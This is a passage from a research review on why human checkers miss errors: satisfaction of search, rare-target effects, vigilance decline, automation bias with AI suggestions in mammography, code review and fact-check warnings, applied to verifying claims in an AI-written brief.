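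Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two experiments of their own, in which 59 students searched for Ts and Os. The early measure showed a significant effect in both experiments. After the correction, the effect disappeared, and the data were at least 4.5 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. When they corrected the results of a letter experiment that Adamo, Cox and others published in 2019, the effect shrank from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations but remained clearly significant.

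The 2019 experiment already used matched triplets as a safeguard. For each two-target display, the researchers made two single-target displays that were identical except that an ordinary letter replaced one of the Ts, and they compared performance only on matching displays. This lowered the effect only to 1.50, because a given display is not equally hard every time someone looks at it. If the layout determined which T was easier, then in layouts where participants found the pale T first, they should also have found it faster than the other T when each appeared alone. This was true of fewer than half of those layouts. A participant's luck or alertness at that moment evidently mattered a good deal, and excluding displays by order of detection still removes the trials in which she was lucky. Matched images avoid this bias if the experimenters count every detection, regardless of order.

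By that standard the 1990 experiment is sound, since Berbaum's group included the cases in which readers missed the nodule. Some later radiology studies are less sound. In *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues used 46 cases with a subtle fracture and, in one condition, swapped in an X-ray that showed an additional fracture. They reported that readers detected fewer subtle fractures in the cases where those readers had reported the additional one. Becker and colleagues point out that the effect was not significant over all cases, and became significant only after the researchers dropped the 15% of cases in which readers had missed the additional fracture. Readers rarely miss both fractures, so they had probably found the subtle one in most of the dropped cases.

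Nobody knows how many other published effects would remain after the correction, because most papers don't report how often people found the targets in each order. The early measure can also show a difference in satisfaction of search between conditions where there is none, if the order of detection varies more in one condition than in the other.

### Ghosts in the forest

Hollingworth and colleagues' experiment, published in August 2026, addresses both the biased counting and the time readers spend reporting a find. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, whose tangle of edges resembles dense breast tissue on a mammogram. An algorithm placed one face where it stood out from its surroundings and another where it blended in. Each of 36 scenes came in three versions, with the obvious face, the faint face or both. Each participant saw only one version of a scene,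 and different groups saw different versions. Another 24 scenes contained one obvious face or none.

Sixty volunteers recruited online had 30 minutes to search all 60 scenes for "ghosts". They knew that a scene could contain two faces, one or none. They clicked on each face they found, rated their confidence and judged whether the face was happy or angry. They then resumed searching until they decided to move on. The researchers later gave 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna a shorter version, with 15 minutes for 30 scenes.

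| | 60 volunteers | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face detected when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint face detected beside an obvious one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Rate to expect after an obvious find, if there is no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Rate observed after an obvious find | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Time before giving up, faint face alone and missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, obvious face found and faint one missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

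The volunteers found 95% of the obvious faces, with or without a faint one in the scene. An obvious face cut their detection of the faint one by about ten percentage points. This comparison counts detections in any order, so it avoids the bias that Becker found. When volunteers found the obvious face first, their detection rate for the faint one was 46.2%. The early measure would have used a benchmark of 58.3% and given a loss of 12 points. Becker's formula lowers the benchmark to 55.4%, which gives a loss of about nine.

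The researchers tested whether people gave up sooner after finding one face by comparing two kinds of scene in which volunteers missed the faint face. When the faint face was the only one, volunteers searched for 16.5 seconds before moving on. When they had found an obvious face in the same scene, they searched for 12.8 seconds, not counting the time they took to report it.

Volunteers who searched for longer after a find also detected more of the faint faces that appeared beside obvious ones (r = 0.54). The researchers measured each person's average search time after a find in scenes with only an obvious face, so that it was independent of the results they wanted to predict. It ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. The correlation could simply mean that diligent people find more faces, so a more informative measure is the size of the effect, the gap between a person's detection of faint faces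 alone and beside an obvious one. Volunteers who searched for longer tended to have a smaller gap, but this correlation was weaker (r = −0.32), and differences in search time account for only about 10% of the variation in the gap between people. Difference scores from 12 scenes of each kind are noisy, so the true relationship may be stronger. Even so, other causes could play a large part, as Hollingworth and colleagues acknowledge.

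Giving up sooner after finding one face can be sensible, although the paper's title calls it "premature termination". Of a volunteer's 60 scenes, 24 had only an obvious face, 12 had both kinds, 12 had only a faint face and 12 had none. If she found an obvious face, the chance that the scene also held a faint one was 12 in 36, or one in three, compared with 12 in 24, or one in two, if she had ruled out an obvious face. A searcher who knew these numbers would have given up sooner after a find. The volunteers didn't know them, although they could have picked up a rough idea as they went along. They averaged 18.6 seconds per scene, so they needed only about 19 of their 30 minutes. Whether they should have searched longer depends on how much it matters to miss a face, and in this experiment there was no penalty for missing one.

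Results from an earlier version of the task suggest that such expectations do matter. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2023) varied the share of two-face images between groups. The effect was larger in the group that rarely saw two faces together.

The radiologists were better than the volunteers at finding a faint face on its own, and they spent longer on each scene, but the presence of an obvious face reduced their detection of faint ones by more. Their drop of 18.5 points is a rough estimate, because each radiologist saw only six scenes with a lone faint face and six with both, and only 18 took part, fewer than half of the 40 the researchers had calculated they would need. A programming error also prevented the researchers from subtracting reporting time. If the radiologists took about as long to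 report as the volunteers, who averaged 3.8 seconds, their search after a find lasted closer to 17.5 seconds than 21.2. They used nearly all of their 15 minutes, so time pressure may have contributed to their stopping early, though it probably didn't for the volunteers.

The researchers did not pre-register the study, and searching for ghosts in a jungle scene differs from a radiologist's work. Their results nevertheless strengthen the case for early stopping, which the 2021 review had treated as the least well-supported explanation. The researchers suggest that early stopping appeared in their task because the faint faces were very hard to see and participants could not be sure they had searched a whole scene.

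### Virtual mammograms

The largest recent estimate comes from *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023), which tested 34 people with experience in breast imaging and 42 students without any. Participants searched computer-generated mammograms containing up to two lesions, each either a mass or a calcification (a small deposit of calcium). They detected 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone but only 29.6% of second lesions, a gap of 22.6 percentage points. Experience made no difference to the size of the gap.

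Much of that gap could be an artefact. The researchers used matched triplets, but they compared single lesions with whichever lesion a searcher had not found first, the procedure Becker criticised. The two lesions were also closer in difficulty than an obvious face and a faint one, so the order of detection probably varied a lot. If both lesions were equally hard and chance alone decided which ones a searcher spotted, the expected rate for second lesions under Becker's formula would be 35% even with no effect. The real effect would then be about six points rather than 22.6. This is a rough calculation, since some images were surely harder than others.

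The study also tested perceptual set. After finding one lesion, students detected 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind but only 18.9% of the other kind. The experienced searchers detected about 30% of each kind, perhaps because they know that masses and calcifications can occur together. However, all the masses were identical, as were all the calcifications, and participants could not zoom in or adjust the contrast. More than half of the searchers' responses included a false alarm, and the experienced group did not do significantly better than the students. Because trained readers had so little advantage on this task, the results may not generalize well to how they read real mammograms.

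### What the experiments varied

Hypothesis (a), that finding one error makes a checker more likely to miss another, is well supported for images. The effect appears in both lay people and radiologists, in matched images with every detection counted. But it is smaller and less dependable than the early studies suggested. It vanished from Becker's data after correction, it did not appear when the added fractures were serious, and in the 2015 chest images it took the form of reluctance to report. In documents, the effect could be weaker still, because catching a fabrication makes a checker suspicious.

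The findings on search time are also relevant to hypothesis (c), that checkers stop before they reach the error. The CT and ghost experiments indicate that finding one target can make people search less for others. For the same reason, an analyst who catches a wrong founding year in the third claim might never check the fourteenth.

None of these experiments tests hypothesis (b), that confirming accurate claims makes a checker more likely to miss an error she reaches. Berbaum added a nodule to a chest image and Hollingworth added a face to a forest scene, but neither varied how much healthy tissue or empty forest people had to rule out before reaching the target. The closest match to an all-accurate brief is a forest scene with no faces. Volunteers searched such scenes for an average of 17.2 seconds, longer than scenes where they had found an obvious face and missed a faint one. But search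 time does not measure how well people recognise a target when they get to it. To test whether a run of correct items dulls that recognition, an experimenter would have to keep the error the same and vary the number of correct items before it.

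## Rare errors after long runs of correct items

Experiments on rare targets resemble the analyst's task more closely than experiments on second targets do. A screener looking for 20 weapons in 1,000 bags spends nearly all her time confirming that bags are harmless, much as the analyst spends most of hers confirming that claims are accurate. At this 2% prevalence, she clears on average 49 harmless bags for each bag that holds a weapon, compared with one at 50% prevalence. Changing the prevalence therefore changes how many harmless bags come before each weapon, although it changes other things too.

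### How often people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search displays somewhat like the ones airport screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that these people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group found the same pattern when volunteers from the general public searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Wolfe explains in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the same weapons appeared in both conditions, but among different numbers of bags, say 20 weapons in 40 bags or 20 in 1,000. The volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons at the higher prevalence and about 40% at the lower one.

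At 2% prevalence, a volunteer has to search 25 times as many bags to encounter the same number of weapons, so boredom or fatigue could account for some of the extra misses. That objection applies less to a study of working radiologists by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a Boston hospital's screening service, which raised the share of cancer cases only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

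Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists should try harder when the patients seem real. But a false alarm in the laboratory does not send a woman for further tests, so the readers there had less reason to avoid flagging cases.

The most extreme figures come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on luggage. Of its 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science article *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted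 for about 92% of the variation in detection.

These comparisons are between different items, and some of the rarest may have been harder to recognise. They also concern how rare one kind of target is, and a kind can be rare even when targets overall are common. A checker who regularly catches wrong percentages could similarly overlook an invented lawsuit because she has never come across one before.

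### Why the misses rise

When targets are rare, people become reluctant to report them. Radiologists in 2015 were similarly reluctant to report other abnormalities on chest images with an added nodule. Psychologists call such reluctance a shift in the criterion and distinguish it from a loss of sensitivity, meaning a reduced ability to tell targets from other items. In a simple model, each item seems more or less suspicious to the searcher, on a scale measured in standard deviations. Harmless items average 0 and targets average 2, and both follow a bell curve. A searcher who reports everything above 1 misses 16% of the targets and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless items. If she raises her criterion to 2, she misses half the targets and flags only 2% of the harmless items, although she can tell the two apart as well as before.

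A higher criterion makes sense when targets are rare, because most suspicious-looking items are then harmless. Let p be the prevalence and d′ the distance between the two averages. A searcher who wants to be right as often as possible should set her criterion at

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

| Distance between averages (d′) | Prevalence | Best criterion | Targets missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
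| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.9 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 3.3 | 4% | 0.05% |

A searcher who follows this rule misses 83% of hard-to-see targets when prevalence is 2%. The rule treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, which is wrong for tumours and weapons. When targets are easy to see, the same fall in prevalence raises her miss rate far less.

The evidence for a criterion shift is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%, drawn from 29 publications. They found a large criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations and no reliable change in sensitivity. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than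 half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

The mammogram results fit this account less well. Radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. Assuming bell curves like those above, a higher criterion alone would have cut false alarms to about 10% while raising misses from 12% to 30%. Radiologists in the clinic may therefore also have searched less thoroughly, though 50 healthy cases are too few to settle the question.

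The other main explanation is that people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people answer "no target" faster and look at fewer of the objects in each display. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested in 2005 that each correct "no target" answer encourages people to end the next search a little earlier. This closely resembles the suspicion that verified claims make a checker stop too soon.

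Quitting early and raising the criterion are separate processes. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting targets in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search. Searchers raised more false alarms but did not answer "target" any faster, and their rare "no target" answers became much slower, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). Hurried answers therefore did not cause the extra false alarms.

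Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third mechanism, haste, in 2007. After hundreds of displays without a target, a person may press "no" before she can act on what she has seen. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays for tools among toys, birds and other objects, averaging less than three seconds per display. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Those with the key at first missed 8% and 27%, but their corrections lowered this to 4% and 10%, so they had noticed most of the rare tools they initially missed.

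Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct themselves. That conclusion was too strong for a study with ten people in each group, because the 10% error rate was still more than twice the 4% rate. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers third-of-a-second clips of traffic, with a hazard in either 50% or 4% of them. The drivers missed rare hazards more than twice as often as common ones. The effect persisted in follow-up experiments where drivers could change their answers, and in one where the researchers warned them about it beforehand.

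### Which mechanisms could affect a claim checker

Haste should matter little to an analyst who spends three minutes on a claim and can go back to it, but it could matter more to someone working through a queue who clicks "approve" every few seconds.

The analyst could give up too early at two points. She might stop before she reaches claim 14, as in hypothesis (c). Or she might reach it and open the annual report, but close the report before she finds the table with the 11%. The second failure falls under hypothesis (b), because she had started to check the claim.

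A higher criterion is most dangerous when a claim is open to interpretation. The gap between 18% and 11% is about as clear as a mismatch can be, so it resembles the bottom half of the table. But if the annual report left out orders that customers place online and collect in a shop, an analyst who expects no errors could decide that the model must have included them and accept the 18%.

A checker's criterion may not shift much unless she learns how rare errors are. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The effect depended on such feedback in Kosovicheva's road experiments and in an earlier experiment, described by Caruso and colleagues, in which people judged whether two unfamiliar faces matched. Matching faces is probably the closest of these tasks to checking a claim, since both involve comparing two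 things and looking for a difference. Feedback isn't essential in every task, however, since Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving any.

Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes instead broaden a category to include borderline cases when it becomes rare. An analyst who keeps finding no errors might similarly start to flag harmless rounding differences.

Opening a source gives the analyst some feedback, since she learns that a claim was accurate when, for example, the store count matches the annual report. But nobody tells her when she has accepted a false claim, so errors will seem at least as rare to her as they are. If the laboratory results carry over, that should raise her criterion for calling a claim false. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of common targets with feedback can lower the criterion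 again, but with more false alarms.

These results do not establish that the run of correct items itself lowers detection. Fleck and Mitroff displayed the prevalence level on screen before each set of 200 trials, and Kosovicheva and colleagues told drivers in the low-prevalence condition that hazards would be relatively rare. These participants could have raised their criterion before ruling out any items. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations from experience and expectations from instructions affect search differently. Hypothesis (b) concerns the effect of experience.

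### Turning every cube

In most of these experiments, everything a person needs to see is already on the screen, but the analyst has to open something for each claim. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, studied a search closer to hers in this respect. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls on the faces of virtual cubes, and had to rotate each cube with a cursor to see its hidden sides. In one experiment, 53 people searched four cubes at a time, and in another, 50 people searched eight. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group with a T in either 10% or 50% of trials. Each person completed up to 120 trials without feedback.

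Both groups revealed about 95% of the cubes' hidden faces before answering that there was no T, although the researchers had expected people to check fewer faces when Ts were rare. The data on faces revealed were at least four times as likely if how often Ts appeared made no difference as if it did. People who seldom saw a T also spent as long on these trials as the others and turned the cubes just as fast. Doubling the number of cubes did not make people less thorough.

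Participants still missed more Ts when Ts were rare. A typical participant missed roughly one T in four at 10% prevalence and one in eight at 50%, according to the fitted models. In about 92% of the low-prevalence group's misses, the T was plainly visible from the start or the participant had already turned it into view, so early quitting explains very few of these misses. Dewis and colleagues think that people raised their criterion, as in ordinary search. They also cite Solman and colleagues' finding that people often fail to notice targets while handling objects, which would account for the high miss rate in both groups.

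A face counted as revealed after a quarter of a second on screen, so the 95% may include faces that people never looked at properly. The prevalence effect was also weaker than usual, perhaps because 10% is not very rare or because nobody received feedback.

Opening a source is more like turning a cube than scanning an X-ray, because the evidence is hidden until someone acts and it is easy to keep track of which items have been checked. A radiologist can mistakenly believe she has looked at every part of a film, but an analyst is less likely to believe she has opened an annual report when she hasn't.

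The cube task encourages thorough checking more than claim verification does, for two reasons. First, searching all four cubes took about 20 seconds, while checking a single claim can take minutes, and people may stop being exhaustive when checking takes that long. Dewis and colleagues expect people to be less thorough in messier, real-world searches. Second, the visible side of a cube gives no hint of the letter on the back, whereas a claim can look plausible enough to go unchecked.

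If the cube results carry over, even people who open every source (100% exhaustiveness) could have the evidence in front of them and still accept a false claim.

### Tiredness and complacency

By claim 14 the analyst has also been working for a while. People who watch for occasional signals tend to do worse over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The comparison with document checking is loose, because a claim stays on the page after a lapse of attention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments pass quickly, so a participant whose attention lapses has no second chance to see them.

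One theory of the decline is that people withdraw their effort and carry on mindlessly. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this with measures of mental workload and stress in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, and concluded instead that the decline comes from the limits of attention under sustained effort. If they are right, checking 13 demanding claims could make the analyst less attentive whether or not the claims were accurate.

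Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants monitor an automated system for failures. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant level of reliability caught substantially fewer failures than people whose system varied in reliability. Time on task doesn't explain this difference, which the researchers called "complacency". When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability.

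This evidence suggests that a reliable model poses a greater risk to an analyst who checks a brief between phone calls than to one who sets aside an hour for it. But a system with constant reliability still fails occasionally, so its operators did not see one unbroken run of correct behaviour. The experiment is better evidence that consistently reliable automation shifts people's attention to other work than that confirming correct items makes them worse at comparing.

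### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

A mammogram experiment followed the sequence in hypothesis (b), with an AI system that appeared reliable and then made mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

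When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in a study published in July 2026, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. Readers also made fewer and shorter fixations on these cases, which suggests they examined the images less closely. A higher criterion alone would not produce this change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or from designs with important limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm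 is.

Dratsch's design is limited as a test of hypothesis (b) because all 27 radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first. They may have followed the later wrong suggestions because the correct ones had made them trust the source, but people can also lean towards any rating they are shown. Separating these explanations would have required some radiologists to see the same 12 wrong suggestions after a first set that contained errors or had no suggestions at all. The run of correct suggestions also ended early, since three in ten of the later ones were wrong. The averages therefore combine responses to the first error, when trust should have been highest, with responses to later errors, up to the twelfth.

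## Fact-checking, peer review and code review of human work

Programmers, journal reviewers and news readers all check other people's writing for errors, which is closer to the analyst's task than searching luggage or mammograms. Most experiments with them were designed to answer other questions. The results bear on the three hypotheses only where an experiment compared groups that differed in what participants had already found or confirmed.

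### A bug that someone else has pointed out

Before a change to a program goes into use, another developer usually reads it and comments on any problems, a practice called code review. Reviewers can normally see each other's comments. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli asked whether a comment about one bug makes the next reviewer miss others.

In one experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two pieces of Java code. Each piece had three bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. About half the developers also saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. In code A, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers seldom look for because they assume another part of the program handles it. In code B, it was about a logic error of a kind that reviewers normally look for.

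| Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code A, same kind as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Code A, different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Code B, same kind as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Code B, different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment on code A worked as a reminder. Developers who hadn't seen it said they don't generally look for such bugs, and most of those who had seen it then found another. Similarly, a colleague's note that one quotation in the grocery brief is attributed to the wrong speaker could prompt the analyst to check who said the others.

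The main test of hypothesis (a), that finding one error makes a checker miss another, is how often developers found bugs of a different kind from the one in the comment. Developers who saw a comment found somewhat fewer of these bugs in both pieces of code, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that existing comments don't make reviewers overlook other bugs.

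The experiment was too small to establish that. Across both pieces of code, 63% of developers with a comment found the different bug, compared with 71% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so it easily includes the ten-point loss among Hollingworth's volunteers. Spadini and colleagues argue that the effect would be trivial even if a larger experiment confirmed it. That is fair for code B, but the drop from 82% to 67% in code A would matter a good deal if it were real.

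The developers also had less reason to miss a second error than radiologists do. A radiologist has to find and report the first abnormality herself, whereas reading a comment takes a few seconds. The researchers had asked the developers to find as many bugs as possible, so they had reason to keep looking after learning about one. The bug described in the comment was also in the code given to the group without a comment, so some developers in that group may have found it on their own. Berbaum's comparison avoided this problem because half of his images had no added nodule to find.

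### Errors planted in scientific papers

In the 1990s, medical journals began to test their peer reviewers by sending them manuscripts with planted errors. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious paper with ten major errors, and reviewers found about a third. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had accepted, and the journal's reviewers mentioned two on average.

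A later BMJ trial also tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. The reviewers received three papers during the trial, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, the reviewers found on average 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

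ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, reports that training helped peer reviewers find significantly more major errors at first, but that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, but they spent no more time on their reviews. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

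These papers contained many errors, and reviewers still missed most of them. Checkers can therefore have a high miss rate even without a long run of accurate material to make them less attentive.

The trials may overstate how many faults the reviewers failed to notice. A reviewer's main task is to advise the editor, and a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing every other fault. One find is enough to decide the verdict, as in the original explanation of satisfaction of search.

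All the reviewers of a paper received the same set of errors, so nobody knows how often they would have caught an error if it had been the only one. The spread of their scores is weak evidence about whether finding one error affected finding others. On the paper where reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would have been at most 1.36 if all reviewers were equally good and finding one error had no effect on finding the next. Satisfaction of search, in which finding one error makes a reviewer less likely to find others, would have reduced it further. The wider spread means that some reviewers found several errors and others found hardly any. Differences in skill and effort evidently affected the spread more than any interference between errors did, and they could have hidden such interference.

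### Warnings on some headlines but not others

In 2017 Facebook attached the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false news stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked how such warnings affect the stories that don't carry them.

In the first of two studies, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some saw no warnings, while others saw warnings on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, a warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the presence of warnings also raised the average ratings of the headlines without them, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The researchers call this rise the implied truth effect. It was small, about a third the size of the warning's own effect, but statistically clear once they combined five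 sessions with the same design.

The other study used a blunter warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The researchers asked 1,568 social media users which of 32 headlines, half of them true, they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw those same stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. Participants knew what the stamps meant and that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines.

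| Stamps shown | Unstamped headlines that were true | Would share an unstamped false headline | Would share an unstamped true headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 32 | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| FALSE only | 16 of 20 | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| FALSE and TRUE | 4 of 8 | 26.9% | 35.2% |

A "FALSE" stamp roughly halved people's willingness to share a false headline, from 29.8% to 16.1%, but it also made them more willing to share unstamped headlines. This was reasonable, because the stamps had picked out most of the false headlines, so the unstamped ones were more likely to be true. Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule should react this way. The harm is that the four false headlines the fact-checkers hadn't reached gained credibility along with the true ones.

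In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% of people thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% in the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps. In the second group, a missing stamp clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2019) used similar warnings but saw no change in how accurate people thought the unmarked headlines were. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a rise as small as the one in Pennycook's first study would be easy to miss.

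Even a small rise in belief in unmarked false headlines can add up, because fact-checkers can't examine everything and usually attach warnings only to blatantly false stories. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings increase average belief in false headlines if fact-checkers mark fewer than a third of them. Based on the ratings in their first study, the threshold is about a quarter.

The same thing could happen when two people check a document. Suppose a colleague has crossed out three errors in a brief before it reaches the analyst. If she assumes that he checked every claim, she will trust the ones he didn't cross out. Her detection falls after someone finds an error, as in hypothesis (a), but the reason is that she is wrong about how much he checked. She couldn't make this mistake if she had found the three errors herself, because she would know which claims she hadn't checked.

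The headline readers became more trusting while Spadini's developers showed no clear change, perhaps because a "FALSE" stamp from a fact-checking organisation suggests a systematic search and a single comment from another reviewer doesn't. The developers also had instructions to look for bugs, while the headline readers only had to say what they believed or would share.

The "TRUE" stamps are the closest that these studies come to verified claims. The group that saw these stamps was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group without stamps, though it should have been more willing if confirming some items makes people trust the rest. This is only weak evidence against hypothesis (b), that confirming accurate claims makes a checker more likely to miss an error she reaches, because no group saw "TRUE" stamps without "FALSE" ones and the participants hadn't checked anything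 themselves. The headlines also came from different publishers, so an accurate story from one is little evidence about a story from another, whereas the claims in the grocery brief share an author. Half the headlines were true in every group, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when nearly everything is accurate.

### Which fact-checks people open

Fact-checks can also mislead people by being wrong or unclear. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. One group saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 below every headline, while another could click to open it. A third group saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw none.

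ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It was right about only three of the 20 true headlines, wrong about four and unsure about 13. Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 percentage points lower with ChatGPT's fact-checks than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

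The decrease in the paper's title refers to particular headlines. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by almost 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by nine points, though this figure is based on only two headlines. The rise may resemble the implied truth effect. Participants saw ChatGPT call 22 headlines false, so they could have read "unsure" as mild approval, and 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were indeed true.

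DeVerna himself called this version of ChatGPT outdated in Dolan's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (2025). The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate AI fact-checks are now, but better evidence of how people respond to wrong or hesitant verdicts and how many verdicts they choose to read.

The group that could choose whether to open the fact-checks is relevant to hypothesis (c), that checkers stop before they reach the error. Participants who judged accuracy opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 (54%), but few opened close to that number. Among everyone who had the choice, about half opened nearly all the fact-checks, 37 on average, and the rest opened only seven or eight. People didn't open significantly more fact-checks for false headlines than for true ones, so those who checked selectively weren't concentrating on the headlines that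 most needed checking.

If reading one fact-check after another had gradually persuaded people to stop, more of them should have had middling totals. Many seem to have decided early whether to read the fact-checks. The totals can't settle this, because someone who stopped after the first eight headlines would have the same total as someone who picked out eight odd-looking ones along the way. Only the first person stopped in the sense of hypothesis (c).

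People also didn't always accept the fact-checks they opened. Among the false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false, people were 29 points more likely to believe a headline if they had opened its fact-check. The fact-checks may not have caused this, since people could have opened them mainly for headlines they already found believable.

### Files at the end of the list

A proposed change to a program often affects several files, which most code-review tools list alphabetically. According to figures presented by Never Work in Theory (2022), a site about software research, over half of reviews start with the top file, and almost 40% of a reviewer's moves between files are to the next one on the list. A file's position is therefore a rough guide to how much a reviewer has read before reaching it.

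Code reviewers comment less on files that appear later in a review. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (The Shape of Code, 2022) estimated the drop in the same data at around 16% per file, which would leave the fifth file with half as many comments as the first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker version of the pattern in the development of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool.

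A file might get fewer comments because it has fewer problems. Test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet and get fewer comments wherever they appear. Fregnan and colleagues controlled for this and for the amount of new code, and a file's position still mattered. However, the number of comments doesn't show how many bugs reviewers found.

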